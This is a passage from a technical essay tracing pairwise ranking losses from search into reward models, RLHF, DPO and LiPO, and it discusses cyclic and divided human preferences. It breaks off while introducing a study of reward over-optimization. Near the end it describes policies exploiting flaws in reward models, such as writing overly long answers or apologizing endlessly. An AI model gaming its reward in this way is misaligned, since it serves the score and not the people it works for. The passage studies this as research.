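Developers also receive the prompts that people send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the Arena's data. To test how much such data could help, they trained three versions of a small model. The version trained without Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5 percent of a fixed set of Arena prompts, while the version whose training mixture was 70 percent Arena data won on 49.9 percent. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. LMArena points out that a language model judged the answers to the Arena prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how many points a developer would gain from human voters.

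Retiring old models causes a different problem, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that a score means the same thing in every comparison. The Arena's prompts have changed, with more mathematics, code and languages other than English. A model retired early keeps a score based on the old mixture of prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues found that withdrawing one model halfway through changed the order of the others. The simulation used invented win rates, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how much it has affected the real leaderboard.

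## Training a language-model reward model on pairs

Chatbot Arena uses votes to score whole models. A reward model learns from the same kind of comparison but scores individual responses, including ones that nobody has compared. It corresponds to the ranker in a search engine, with the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. It takes the text of the prompt and the response as input, rather than a list of hand-made features. A search engine uses its scores to sort existing documents, whereas a reward model's scores are used to train another language model, the policy, to write better responses.

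### From comparisons to a trained policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this approach at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. They started with a language model that they had trained to imitate human-written summaries, then followed these steps:

1. Sample summaries of each post from the current policy and other sources, including the summary by the person who wrote the post.
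2. Show people two summaries of the same post and ask which is better.
3. Take a copy of the starting model and add a layer that outputs a single number.
4. Train this copy, now the reward model, by minimizing the logistic pairwise loss on the comparisons.
5. Train the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes summaries with high scores more likely.

The reward model's added layer starts with random weights, but the rest of the model can already process language, so it only has to learn from the comparisons what people prefer. After training a new policy, the researchers could collect comparisons of its summaries and repeat the process.

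The full dataset had 64,832 comparisons. Doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percent, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 percent. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger of their two main reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, preferred the original 97 percent of the time. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version only 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people.

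In the last step, the policy's reward is not just the reward model's score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. It also includes a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response ten times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23. The penalty discourages the policy from producing text very different from the reward model's training data, because the reward model's scores for such text are less reliable.

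People preferred summaries generated by a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the original posters' summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

### Four responses and six pairs

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from summaries to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked the models' outputs. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts.

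The researchers had contractors rank four to nine responses at a time to get more comparisons from each prompt. Ranking four responses as A > B > C > D, for example, gives six preference pairs. The table shows the loss for each pair if the reward model scores the four responses 1.0, 0.5, 0.8 and −0.5, respectively.

| Preference pair | Score difference | Logistic pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.474 |
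| A over C | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| A over D | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| B over C | −0.3 | 0.854 |
| B over D | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| C over D | 1.3 | 0.241 |

The average loss is 0.447. B over C contributes the most because it is the only pair in the wrong order.

Nine responses to one prompt give 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because it trained on the same responses repeatedly. They then treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example, which stopped the overfitting and made the model much more accurate on held-out comparisons.

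Grouping the pairs also saves computation. The reward model processes each of the nine responses only once, whereas handling the 36 pairs separately would take 72 passes through the model. A 2006 change to RankNet training made a similar saving by adding up the gradients for each document. Dividing a prompt's loss by its number of pairs stops prompts with nine responses from dominating those with four, as query weights do for queries in search.

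InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a reward model that large could be unstable. The researchers tested whether the reward model had learned the tastes of particular contractors by dividing the contractors into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. It predicted preferences with 69.6 percent accuracy for the held-out group and 72.4 percent for the training groups. In the main evaluation, contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

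### Where the loss came from

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model with RankNet's loss, but they cite the summarization paper rather than RankNet. The summarization paper belongs to a line of work that began with robots and video games. Paul Christiano co-wrote all four main papers in that line, including the InstructGPT paper.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The reward model gave a reward to each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of these rewards. They trained the model with the logistic pairwise loss and treated clips judged equally good as ties, in the same way as RankNet. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward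 on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, one robot learned to do backflips, a task for which no reward function was available.

Christiano and colleagues attribute the loss to the Bradley-Terry model and to a more general choice rule by Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. They also compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess. They cite no papers on search ranking. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, also describes the loss as the Bradley-Terry model fitted with cross-entropy.

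There is still an indirect link to search. Christiano and colleagues say they follow the same basic approach as *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), which used the Ranking SVM and cited Joachims for it. Akrour and colleagues wanted to train swarms of robots, where it is hard to write down what each robot should be rewarded for. Their program demonstrates a behavior, and an expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The Ranking SVM then learns a weighted sum that scores behaviors, and the program uses this score to choose the next one to demonstrate.

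They tested the method on two standard control problems, with a programmed rule standing in for the expert. After about 15 demonstrations, their method matched one that had started with an expert's own demonstration. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists the Ranking SVM's hinge loss among the early ways of learning from such preferences. Christiano and his co-authors therefore built on work that included a method from search, but they replaced its hinge loss with the logistic loss.

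*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) brought the approach to language models. It cites the 2017 paper, but not Bradley and Terry, Luce, Elo or RankNet. Labelers chose the best of four responses, so that they read the prompt only once for several comparisons. The loss was therefore listwise, the same as ListNet's when one item has all the target probability. With the four scores in the table, choosing A has a predicted probability of 0.378 and a loss of 0.974. The choice leaves the order of B, C and D unknown, so it gives less information than a full ranking. In the tests on writing style, 5,000 of these choices were enough for people to prefer the trained model's text to the original model's at least 86 percent of the time.

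The summarization project, which involved several of the same researchers, instead asked labelers to compare two summaries. With only two options, the listwise loss reduces to the logistic pairwise loss. Stiennon and colleagues write that their approach to reward modeling "was developed in prior work on learning to rank". They cite Liu's textbook on the subject and Joachims's work on clicks, but not RankNet or Bradley and Terry.

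The references therefore show two influences, the Bradley-Terry model in 2017 and learning to rank as a field in 2020. They don't show that the loss came from RankNet. Burges and colleagues had reached the same formula for RankNet without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. The reward-model researchers more likely used the formula independently, since the logistic function is a standard way to turn a difference into a probability. But reference lists can't rule out an influence that the researchers didn't mention, or one that reached them through a textbook.

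### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning adds a lot of compute to this process because the policy has to generate new responses throughout training and the reward model has to score them. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for this stage alone to train a policy with 6.7 billion parameters.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. It begins with the policy that maximizes the penalized reward R on average:

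π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of responses with high rewards. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues had already used this formula to estimate the best achievable result in a test where they knew the true reward. DPO rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

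r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Z(x) is difficult to calculate because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, just as adding 10 to every score for a query leaves the order unchanged. If w is the preferred response and l is the other, the score difference is

d = β × (ln[π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − ln[π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)]).

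DPO puts this d into the logistic pairwise loss and trains the policy to minimize that loss. The policy thus acts as its own scoring function, and a response's score depends on how much more likely training has made that response.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.04. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) At the start d is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.02, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so d is 0.1 × ln 3 = 0.11 and the loss falls to 0.640. The worse response can still be more likely when d is positive, as happens if the probabilities change to 0.025 and 0.035 instead.

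According to the 2023 paper, DPO performed as well as or better than existing methods based on reinforcement learning, with almost no tuning. The paper leaves open how well a DPO policy handles unfamiliar prompts compared with one trained on an explicit reward. A separate reward model has an advantage here because it can score new responses to prompts that nobody has labeled. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,000 such prompts, whereas basic DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset.

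### Ranking losses from search

Once the policy supplies a score for each response, other ranking losses can replace the logistic one. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) explicitly treats the problem as learning to rank. The Google team behind it included Xuanhui Wang, who had led the earlier work on LambdaLoss, and Zhen Qin, who had led the earlier work on neural rankers.

"LiPO: Listwise Preference Optimization through Learning-to-Rank" shows that DPO uses RankNet's loss on lists of two responses. A version of SLiC, a competing method, likewise uses the Ranking SVM's hinge loss, and DPO's variant for longer lists uses the ListMLE loss. The paper's own method, LiPO-λ, multiplies each pair's logistic loss by a LambdaRank weight, which depends on the gap between the two responses' labels and on their current ranks.

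LiPO-λ uses the values of the labels, while most other methods use only the order of the responses. Suppose three responses have labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and three others have 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. DPO would treat the two lists identically. In LiPO-λ, the difference in gain between the best and worst responses is about 50 times as large in the first list, so the loss penalizes reversing them much more heavily.

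Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a small language model, using prompts from the Reddit summarization data and from conversations with an AI assistant that Anthropic had collected. A larger model, trained on human preferences, compared the responses two at a time and labeled each one with its average probability of winning. They then trained the small model with seven different losses. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat those in the dataset, according to the labeling model and to PaLM 2, another Google language model.

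| Loss | Summaries, labeling model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Conversations, labeling model | Conversations, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Pointwise logistic | 64.1% | 49.3% | 71.4% | 25.7% |
| Softmax, as in ListNet | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| Hinge, as in the Ranking SVM | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| Logistic, as in RankNet and DPO | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
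| ListMLE | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The pointwise losses did badly, while the hinge, logistic and ListMLE losses gave similar results. Softmax was much worse than RankNet's loss, although it had done better on web search data. Liu and colleagues suggest that softmax is better suited to data such as clicks, where few items have a positive label, than to lists in which every response is plausible.

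LiPO-λ came first in every column, but the labeling model's evaluations are weak evidence because the same model provided the training labels and helped choose which version of each policy to keep. With PaLM 2 as the evaluator, LiPO-λ clearly led DPO on conversations, but their confidence intervals overlapped on summaries. With a larger, 11-billion-parameter policy, the lead on conversations shrank from 3.1 points to 1.0.

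Human raters also favored LiPO-λ. Shown one summary from each method, they chose LiPO-λ's as best 40 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for DPO and 16 percent for ListMLE. For conversations, they chose LiPO-λ 27 percent of the time and DPO and ListMLE 20 percent each. The average quality ratings were closer. On a scale from 1 to 5, LiPO-λ averaged 3.80 on summaries, compared with 3.63 for DPO, and 3.72 on conversations, compared with 3.66.

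Another test used human rankings of three responses instead of labels from a model. LiPO-λ won 27.1 percent of comparisons with the reference responses and DPO won 25.5 percent. The test had only 155 prompts, so the gap amounts to two or three of them.

The experiments give good reason to collect more than two responses per prompt, since most of the methods improved with longer lists. The evidence for LambdaRank's weights is weaker, because the gains over DPO were usually small. Longer lists also take more labeling, because this design requires comparing every pair.

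### Pairwise reward models and their alternatives

The logistic pairwise loss was still in use for reward models in 2025. Xie, Bai and colleagues modify it for language models in their work on pairs of similar responses, and *DAPPER* (2025) uses the original form to teach robots from comparisons of their movements. These are research papers, so they provide little evidence of how much the training of leading commercial models depends on this loss.

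Reinforcement learning can also get rewards from a program that checks responses, when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a programming task comes with tests. This removes the need to collect preferences. A generative judge, a language model that writes an assessment before grading a response or choosing between responses, can also provide rewards. It can apply written criteria without new training data, but writing an assessment takes much more computation than producing one number. A pairwise reward model is therefore most useful when no exact check exists, people can tell which of two responses is better, and training requires very many scores.

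## What the pairwise loss assumes about human judgments

The logistic pairwise loss treats every comparison as a noisy measurement of the difference between two fixed scores. This is reasonable if all the responses can be scored on one scale, if judges differ only by chance, and if their choices depend only on what the responses contain. Researchers had grounds for accepting these assumptions in web search, but not all of those grounds apply to judgments of chatbot responses.

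### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Every response wins half its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair. Its average loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Predicting two-thirds for each of these preferences would lower the loss to 0.637, but no set of scores can produce those predictions.

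Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every judge is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example, the Condorcet paradox. One-third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst; one-third rank them B, C, A; and one-third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

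A single judge who weighs several criteria can also produce a cycle. In an example from *ELSPR* (2025), response A is the most rigorous and the least detailed, B is the most detailed and the least vivid, and C is the most vivid and the least rigorous. Each comes second on the remaining criterion. If the judge prefers whichever response wins on two of the three criteria, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

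Cycles were rare when people judged search results. The assessors in *Here or There* made transitive judgments in more than 99 percent of cases, and *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2017) found a rate of at least 96 percent for the combined judgments of crowd workers. These rates may not hold for chatbot responses, because judging which response is better is a broader question than judging relevance to a query.

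Ordinary preference data can't show how common cycles are among people who judge chatbots. As Sun, Shen and Ton point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, such datasets typically compare each response only once, and a cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt. InstructGPT's contractors judged up to nine responses at a time, but they ranked them, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

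Language models can have cyclic preferences when they act as judges. In experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, the preferences of two Llama models formed cycles in 8 to 11 percent of cases. Position bias may be one cause. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of 20 models, finds that more capable models have fewer cycles and that models with a strong position bias have more. When the study excluded the models with a strong position bias, the link between capability and consistency was no longer statistically significant on one of its two datasets.

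Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can match every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycles. They estimate by simulation that about 6 percent of the possible mixtures of rankings of three responses produce a cycle. If at least three people rank the responses at random, with moderately better responses more likely to come first, the probability of a cycle somewhere approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. They are right that reward models therefore cannot fully capture human preferences, but one cycle among hundreds of responses is enough to make this true, and scores could still order nearly all the other pairs correctly.

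### Vectors instead of scores

A model that reads two responses together can represent a cycle, but it has to run once for every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this cost with a general preference model, which processes each response once and gives it a vector. In the simplest version, response i has two numbers, a(i) and b(i), and the logistic function turns

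a(i) × b(j) − b(i) × a(j)

into the probability that i beats j. If b is 1 for every response, this is a(i) − a(j), the ordinary score difference. If the vectors of A, B and C instead lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, each response beats the next by 0.866. The model also learns a scale for each prompt. A scale of 0.8 lowers 0.866 to 0.693, which gives the probability of two-thirds that scores could not produce.

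On cycles that the researchers constructed from a dataset of rated responses, the vector model predicted every preference correctly, while ordinary reward models were right 50 to 63 percent of the time. This confirms that vectors can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that cycles are common in people's preferences. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, vectors raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 percent for a model with 2 billion parameters, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 percent for one with 8 billion. These are the best results from several vector lengths. The gains may not come from representing cycles, because RewardBench tests only whether a model prefers a good response to a bad one, which doesn't require that ability.

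Two numbers per response are not enough to represent both a cycle and a response that beats everything in it. On the circle, a response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and the members of a cycle never all fit within half a turn. Longer vectors help, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that any fixed length fails for some cycles. The paper therefore adds an ordinary score difference to the vector term, so that a response with a high enough score can beat a whole cycle. With a 2-billion-parameter model, this improved results on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 1.23 percent.

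### Nash learning

If preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response for a policy to learn. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a model of pairwise preferences and looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π's response beats π′'s response).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which in game theory means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the cycle above, a policy that always gives response A loses to C two times in three. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so it is the equilibrium.

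Nash learning preserves less variety than this example suggests. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response whenever a majority prefers that response to each of the others. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53, 52 and 51 percent of the vote, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. Nash learning therefore helps when there is no majority favourite, but it doesn't protect a minority of 49 percent. In practice, some variety remains because training also penalises moving away from the starting model.

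*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the formulation to slightly earlier work on reinforcement learning. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the vector model of Zhang and colleagues.

### Judges who want different things

If 60 percent of people prefer A to B, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. It is the same whether the other 40 percent barely mind A or find it harmful, and whether everyone wavers or two groups firmly disagree. Search engines also average over people, but their assessors applied shared definitions of relevance, and Joachims trained Striver for a small group with similar interests.

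*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' comparisons. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students.

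Suppose 80 percent of the users have high incomes, and including the information benefits each low-income student by 10 points but inconveniences each of the others by 1 point. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so including the information is better overall. But 80 percent of the votes go against it, so the reward model scores a response with the information 1.39 lower than one without it.

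With more than two responses, the learned order follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. The Borda count explains the earlier example, in which three judges rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. B comes first because it has the most wins, although a majority prefers A to B. Without C, A would come first. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the researchers included.

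The Borda count also gives judges a reason to misstate their preferences. If the three who favour A report the ranking A, C, B instead, A comes first with 6 wins, ahead of C with 5 and B with 4.

Averaging over people does no harm if judges' disagreement about each response is independent and follows the same distribution, with mild conditions on its shape. The learned order then matches the order of average benefit. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions differ far more about the grant information than about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because the comparisons don't record how much each person cares.

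Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, a spread of 0.5 for both responses gives a probability of 0.92, and a spread of 2 gives 0.64. The model can thus attribute a divided vote to disagreement about particular responses.

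The researchers tested this on Anthropic's preference data, where labelers judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The reward model isn't told which standard a labeler applied. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, they measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one. On ordinary prompts, they measured how well it predicted helpfulness judgments.

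| Training data and score | Preferred harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both halves, distribution, ordinary use | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both halves, distribution, lowest 1 percent | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use a version that divides the scale into fixed steps. Learning a distribution helped only when each response was judged by the low end of its distribution, which penalizes responses that some labelers would strongly dislike. This makes sense for jailbreaks, but it would make the Pell Grant problem worse, because people disagree about content like the grant information. The method is more dependable for detecting such disagreement. In another version, the responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for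 the helpful half and 0.77 for the harmless half, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

A newer approach fits several orderings at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies it to the choices of language models and explains apparent cycles as a mixture of consistent orderings, like the three groups in the Condorcet paradox. The approach could also give a reward model separate scores for different groups of people. This would require several judgments from each person, because a single anonymous vote on each pair looks the same whether people belong to opposing groups or choose at random.

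### The logistic curve

According to Sun, Shen and Ton, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a fixed true score, that each annotator adds a personal bias to that score, and that the difference between the biases on the two responses being compared follows a logistic distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a model that gives each response a distribution of rewards.

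A search engine uses only the order of the scores, so the exact curve matters little. Sun, Shen and Ton argue that the same is true of a reward model used to choose the best of several language-model responses, because scores in the right order are enough even if the probabilities they imply are wrong. They therefore tried an ordinary classifier, which labels each preferred response 1 and each rejected response 0, ignores the pairing, and uses the predicted log-odds as the score.

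The comparison of Bradley-Terry with the classifier covered more than 12,000 runs with language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human annotators, and wrong labels were added at rates from about 5 to 38 percent. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 responses. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong, and the classifier did better above that. More than 10 percent of human labels are probably wrong, since the graduate students who checked Chatbot Arena's votes disagreed with 17 to 27 percent of them.

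The simulated annotators in this experiment followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because the researchers used a logistic function of the true score difference to decide how often a label was wrong. A failure of the logistic assumption therefore can't explain the classifier's advantage, which may arise because the classifier is less prone to fitting individual errors. In the LiPO experiments, which trained the policy directly, pointwise training did much worse than pairwise training. The classifier is a useful alternative for noisy data, but these results don't justify abandoning pairs.

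### Order, length and style

The order in which options appear affects clicks and some direct comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that GPT-4o slightly favoured responses that came earlier, with correlations between position and judgment of 0.03 to 0.12. *AI Revealed Preferences* found a much stronger bias in some models. On one dataset, position bias was enough to make six of the 20 models choose one of two equally attractive options at least 76 percent of the time.

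Randomizing the order of the responses removes the systematic advantage, as FairPairs does for search results. Suppose A would beat B 70 percent of the time without any bias, and the bias would make the first of two equally good responses win 76 percent of the time. A then wins 88 percent of the time when it comes first and 42 percent when it comes second, for an average of 65 percent. The fitted scores still rank A above B, but the difference between them is 0.63 instead of 0.85.

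Length and style are harder to correct because they are part of the response. OpenAI's summarization reward model was less willing than people to accept an improvement that made a summary shorter. Length also changes the verdict on the vector models. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of preference model, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with its own responses. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a policy would win if the responses were equally long. These are the results after three rounds of the researchers' own training method:

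| Preference model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, scores | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| 2 billion parameters, vectors | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| 8 billion parameters, scores | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| 8 billion parameters, vectors | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The vector models did better on the raw measure but worse on the corrected one, so the experiment gives little reason to think they produced better policies.

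Correcting for length can also remove a real preference, because a longer answer may be more complete. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) used nine measures of quality to predict which of two long answers people preferred. Coherence and completeness counted most, while factual accuracy had only a moderate influence.

Much of their human data comes from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where early comments have longer to collect votes. In the source dataset, a comment therefore counts as preferred over another mainly when it was posted later and has the higher score. This is the same reasoning as Click > Skip Above, and it has the same flaw, since every such pair favours the later comment. The flaw probably matters less here, because a reward model receives the text of a comment but not when it was posted.

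### Ties, strength and the choice of pairs

A labeler who can barely choose and one who is certain produce the same preference pair. Asking labelers how strong their preference is may not recover the difference, because the assessors in *Here or There* rarely agreed on which pages were "definitely" better. Asking several people about the same pair gives RankNet's target probability, but it multiplies the labeling cost and measures how much people agree rather than how strongly each person prefers one item.

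Forcing annotators to choose between equally good responses adds random labels. Training on ties made no difference on RankNet's artificial data, but it may matter more for chatbots, since many prompts have several good answers. Huang and colleagues report that their combined model did particularly well on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests ties.

The choice of pairs affects how many labels are correct. Sun, Shen and Ton calculate that if annotators label 67.5 percent of pairs correctly, doubling the spread of true scores among the responses raises this to 77.8 percent. In simulations, they took ten responses to each prompt and paired either the two middle ones or the best and the worst. The middle pairs often produced reward models that were barely useful. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in score as the middle ones, which suggests that ordinary data collection has the same problem.

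They also paired responses to different prompts, which Joachims had avoided in search. This improved the reward models substantially when responses to the same prompt were similar. But the simulated annotators were reward models, which can compare any two responses by their scores. A person would find it much harder to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre explanation of tax law. Even the simulated annotators' comparisons may not be meaningful, because training on pairs from the same prompt doesn't determine how high one prompt's scores should be relative to another's.

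### Ranking well with the wrong model

One defence of the logistic pairwise loss is that a model can rank items correctly even if its probabilities are wrong. Burges and colleagues took a similar view when they used the logistic formula for RankNet without assuming that true Bradley-Terry probabilities existed.

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) divides preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. Suppose the log-odds are 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.8 for A over C. The Bradley-Terry model requires the last figure to be 2.0, the sum of the first two, so it doesn't fit these preferences. The part that scores can explain is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2, and the cyclic part adds 0.4 to the first two figures and subtracts 0.4 from the third. All three preferences still agree with the order A, B, C. Preferences form a cycle only when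 the cyclic part is large enough to reverse at least one of the preferences that the scores imply.

The RewardBench results also support the defence. An 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary scores reached 90.6 percent, while the 2-billion-parameter model with vectors reached 82.3 percent, so a better language model helped far more than a more flexible model of preference.

The defence is weaker when people disagree about some responses much more than others. In the Pell Grant example, the reward model predicts the majority's choice correctly and still ranks the less beneficial response first. A benchmark labelled by the same majority would not reveal the problem, because the majority's choice would be marked as correct.

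## What changes when the score is optimized and not only sorted

A search engine only sorts pages that already exist, so it can discard the scores once the pages are in order. When a policy is trained on the scores to write new responses, the result depends on the order, the size of the score differences, and the scores for responses unlike any that people compared.

### Offset and scale

The penalty in a policy's reward limits its KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average of ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own responses. The formula for the best policy under this penalty, from which DPO starts, gives the odds between two responses w and l:

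π*(w|x) / π*(l|x) = [π_ref(w|x) / π_ref(l|x)] × exp((r(x, w) − r(x, l)) / β).

Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the order of the responses, the pairwise loss or the best policy, because all three depend only on the differences between scores.

Doubling every score keeps the order but changes the policy. Suppose a prompt has only two responses and the starting model produces them equally often. With a score difference of 1 and β = 0.5, the odds in favor of the better response are exp(2), or 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88.1 percent. With a difference of 2, the odds are 54.6 to 1 and the probability is 98.2 percent. Halving β would have the same effect. If the starting model produced the worse response 100 times as often as the better one, the better response's probability would be only 6.9 percent with a difference of 1 and 35.3 percent with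 a difference of 2, even though the reward model ranks the pair correctly.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same result in terms of votes. If the scores match the Bradley-Terry probabilities, the best policy multiplies the starting odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. A score difference of 1 means that 73.1 percent of raters prefer the higher-scoring response. If both responses start out equally likely, the policy produces that response 73.1 percent of the time when β is 1, and more often when β is smaller.

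Rescaling has no effect on best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n responses and the program returns the one with the highest score. This method still optimizes against the reward model, and a larger n does so more strongly because it selects more extreme scores.

### Responses unlike the training pairs

As training makes high-scoring responses more likely, the policy's output moves away from the responses that people compared, and the pairwise loss does not ensure that scores remain accurate for the new responses.

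*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several ways in which optimizing the score can go wrong, including random error. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Quality can fall when a pattern in the training data stops holding. If longer answers were better in the training pairs, the reward model may favor length without limit, and the policy will learn to write answers that are too long. The researchers had seen this in other experiments.

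*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologizing, and training collapsed.

Search engines have a similar problem with sites tuned to rank higher. If the ranker rewards query words in the title and links from other pages, a site owner can add words and arrange links without making the page more useful. But a site owner usually sees only the page's position, has to guess which features matter, and competes with many pages that nobody has tuned. The search company can also change the ranker or penalize the site. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the training program receives the exact score of every response, and all the responses come from the policy it is adjusting. Once a page ranks first for a query, a higher score gains its owner nothing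 more for that query, whereas the policy's reward keeps rising with the score.

### The first systematic measurement

Over-optimization means that further optimization raises the reward model's score but lowers the true quality of the responses. Researchers had often observed it, but measuring it carefully would have taken a very large number of human judgments. Gao and his co-authors replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth:

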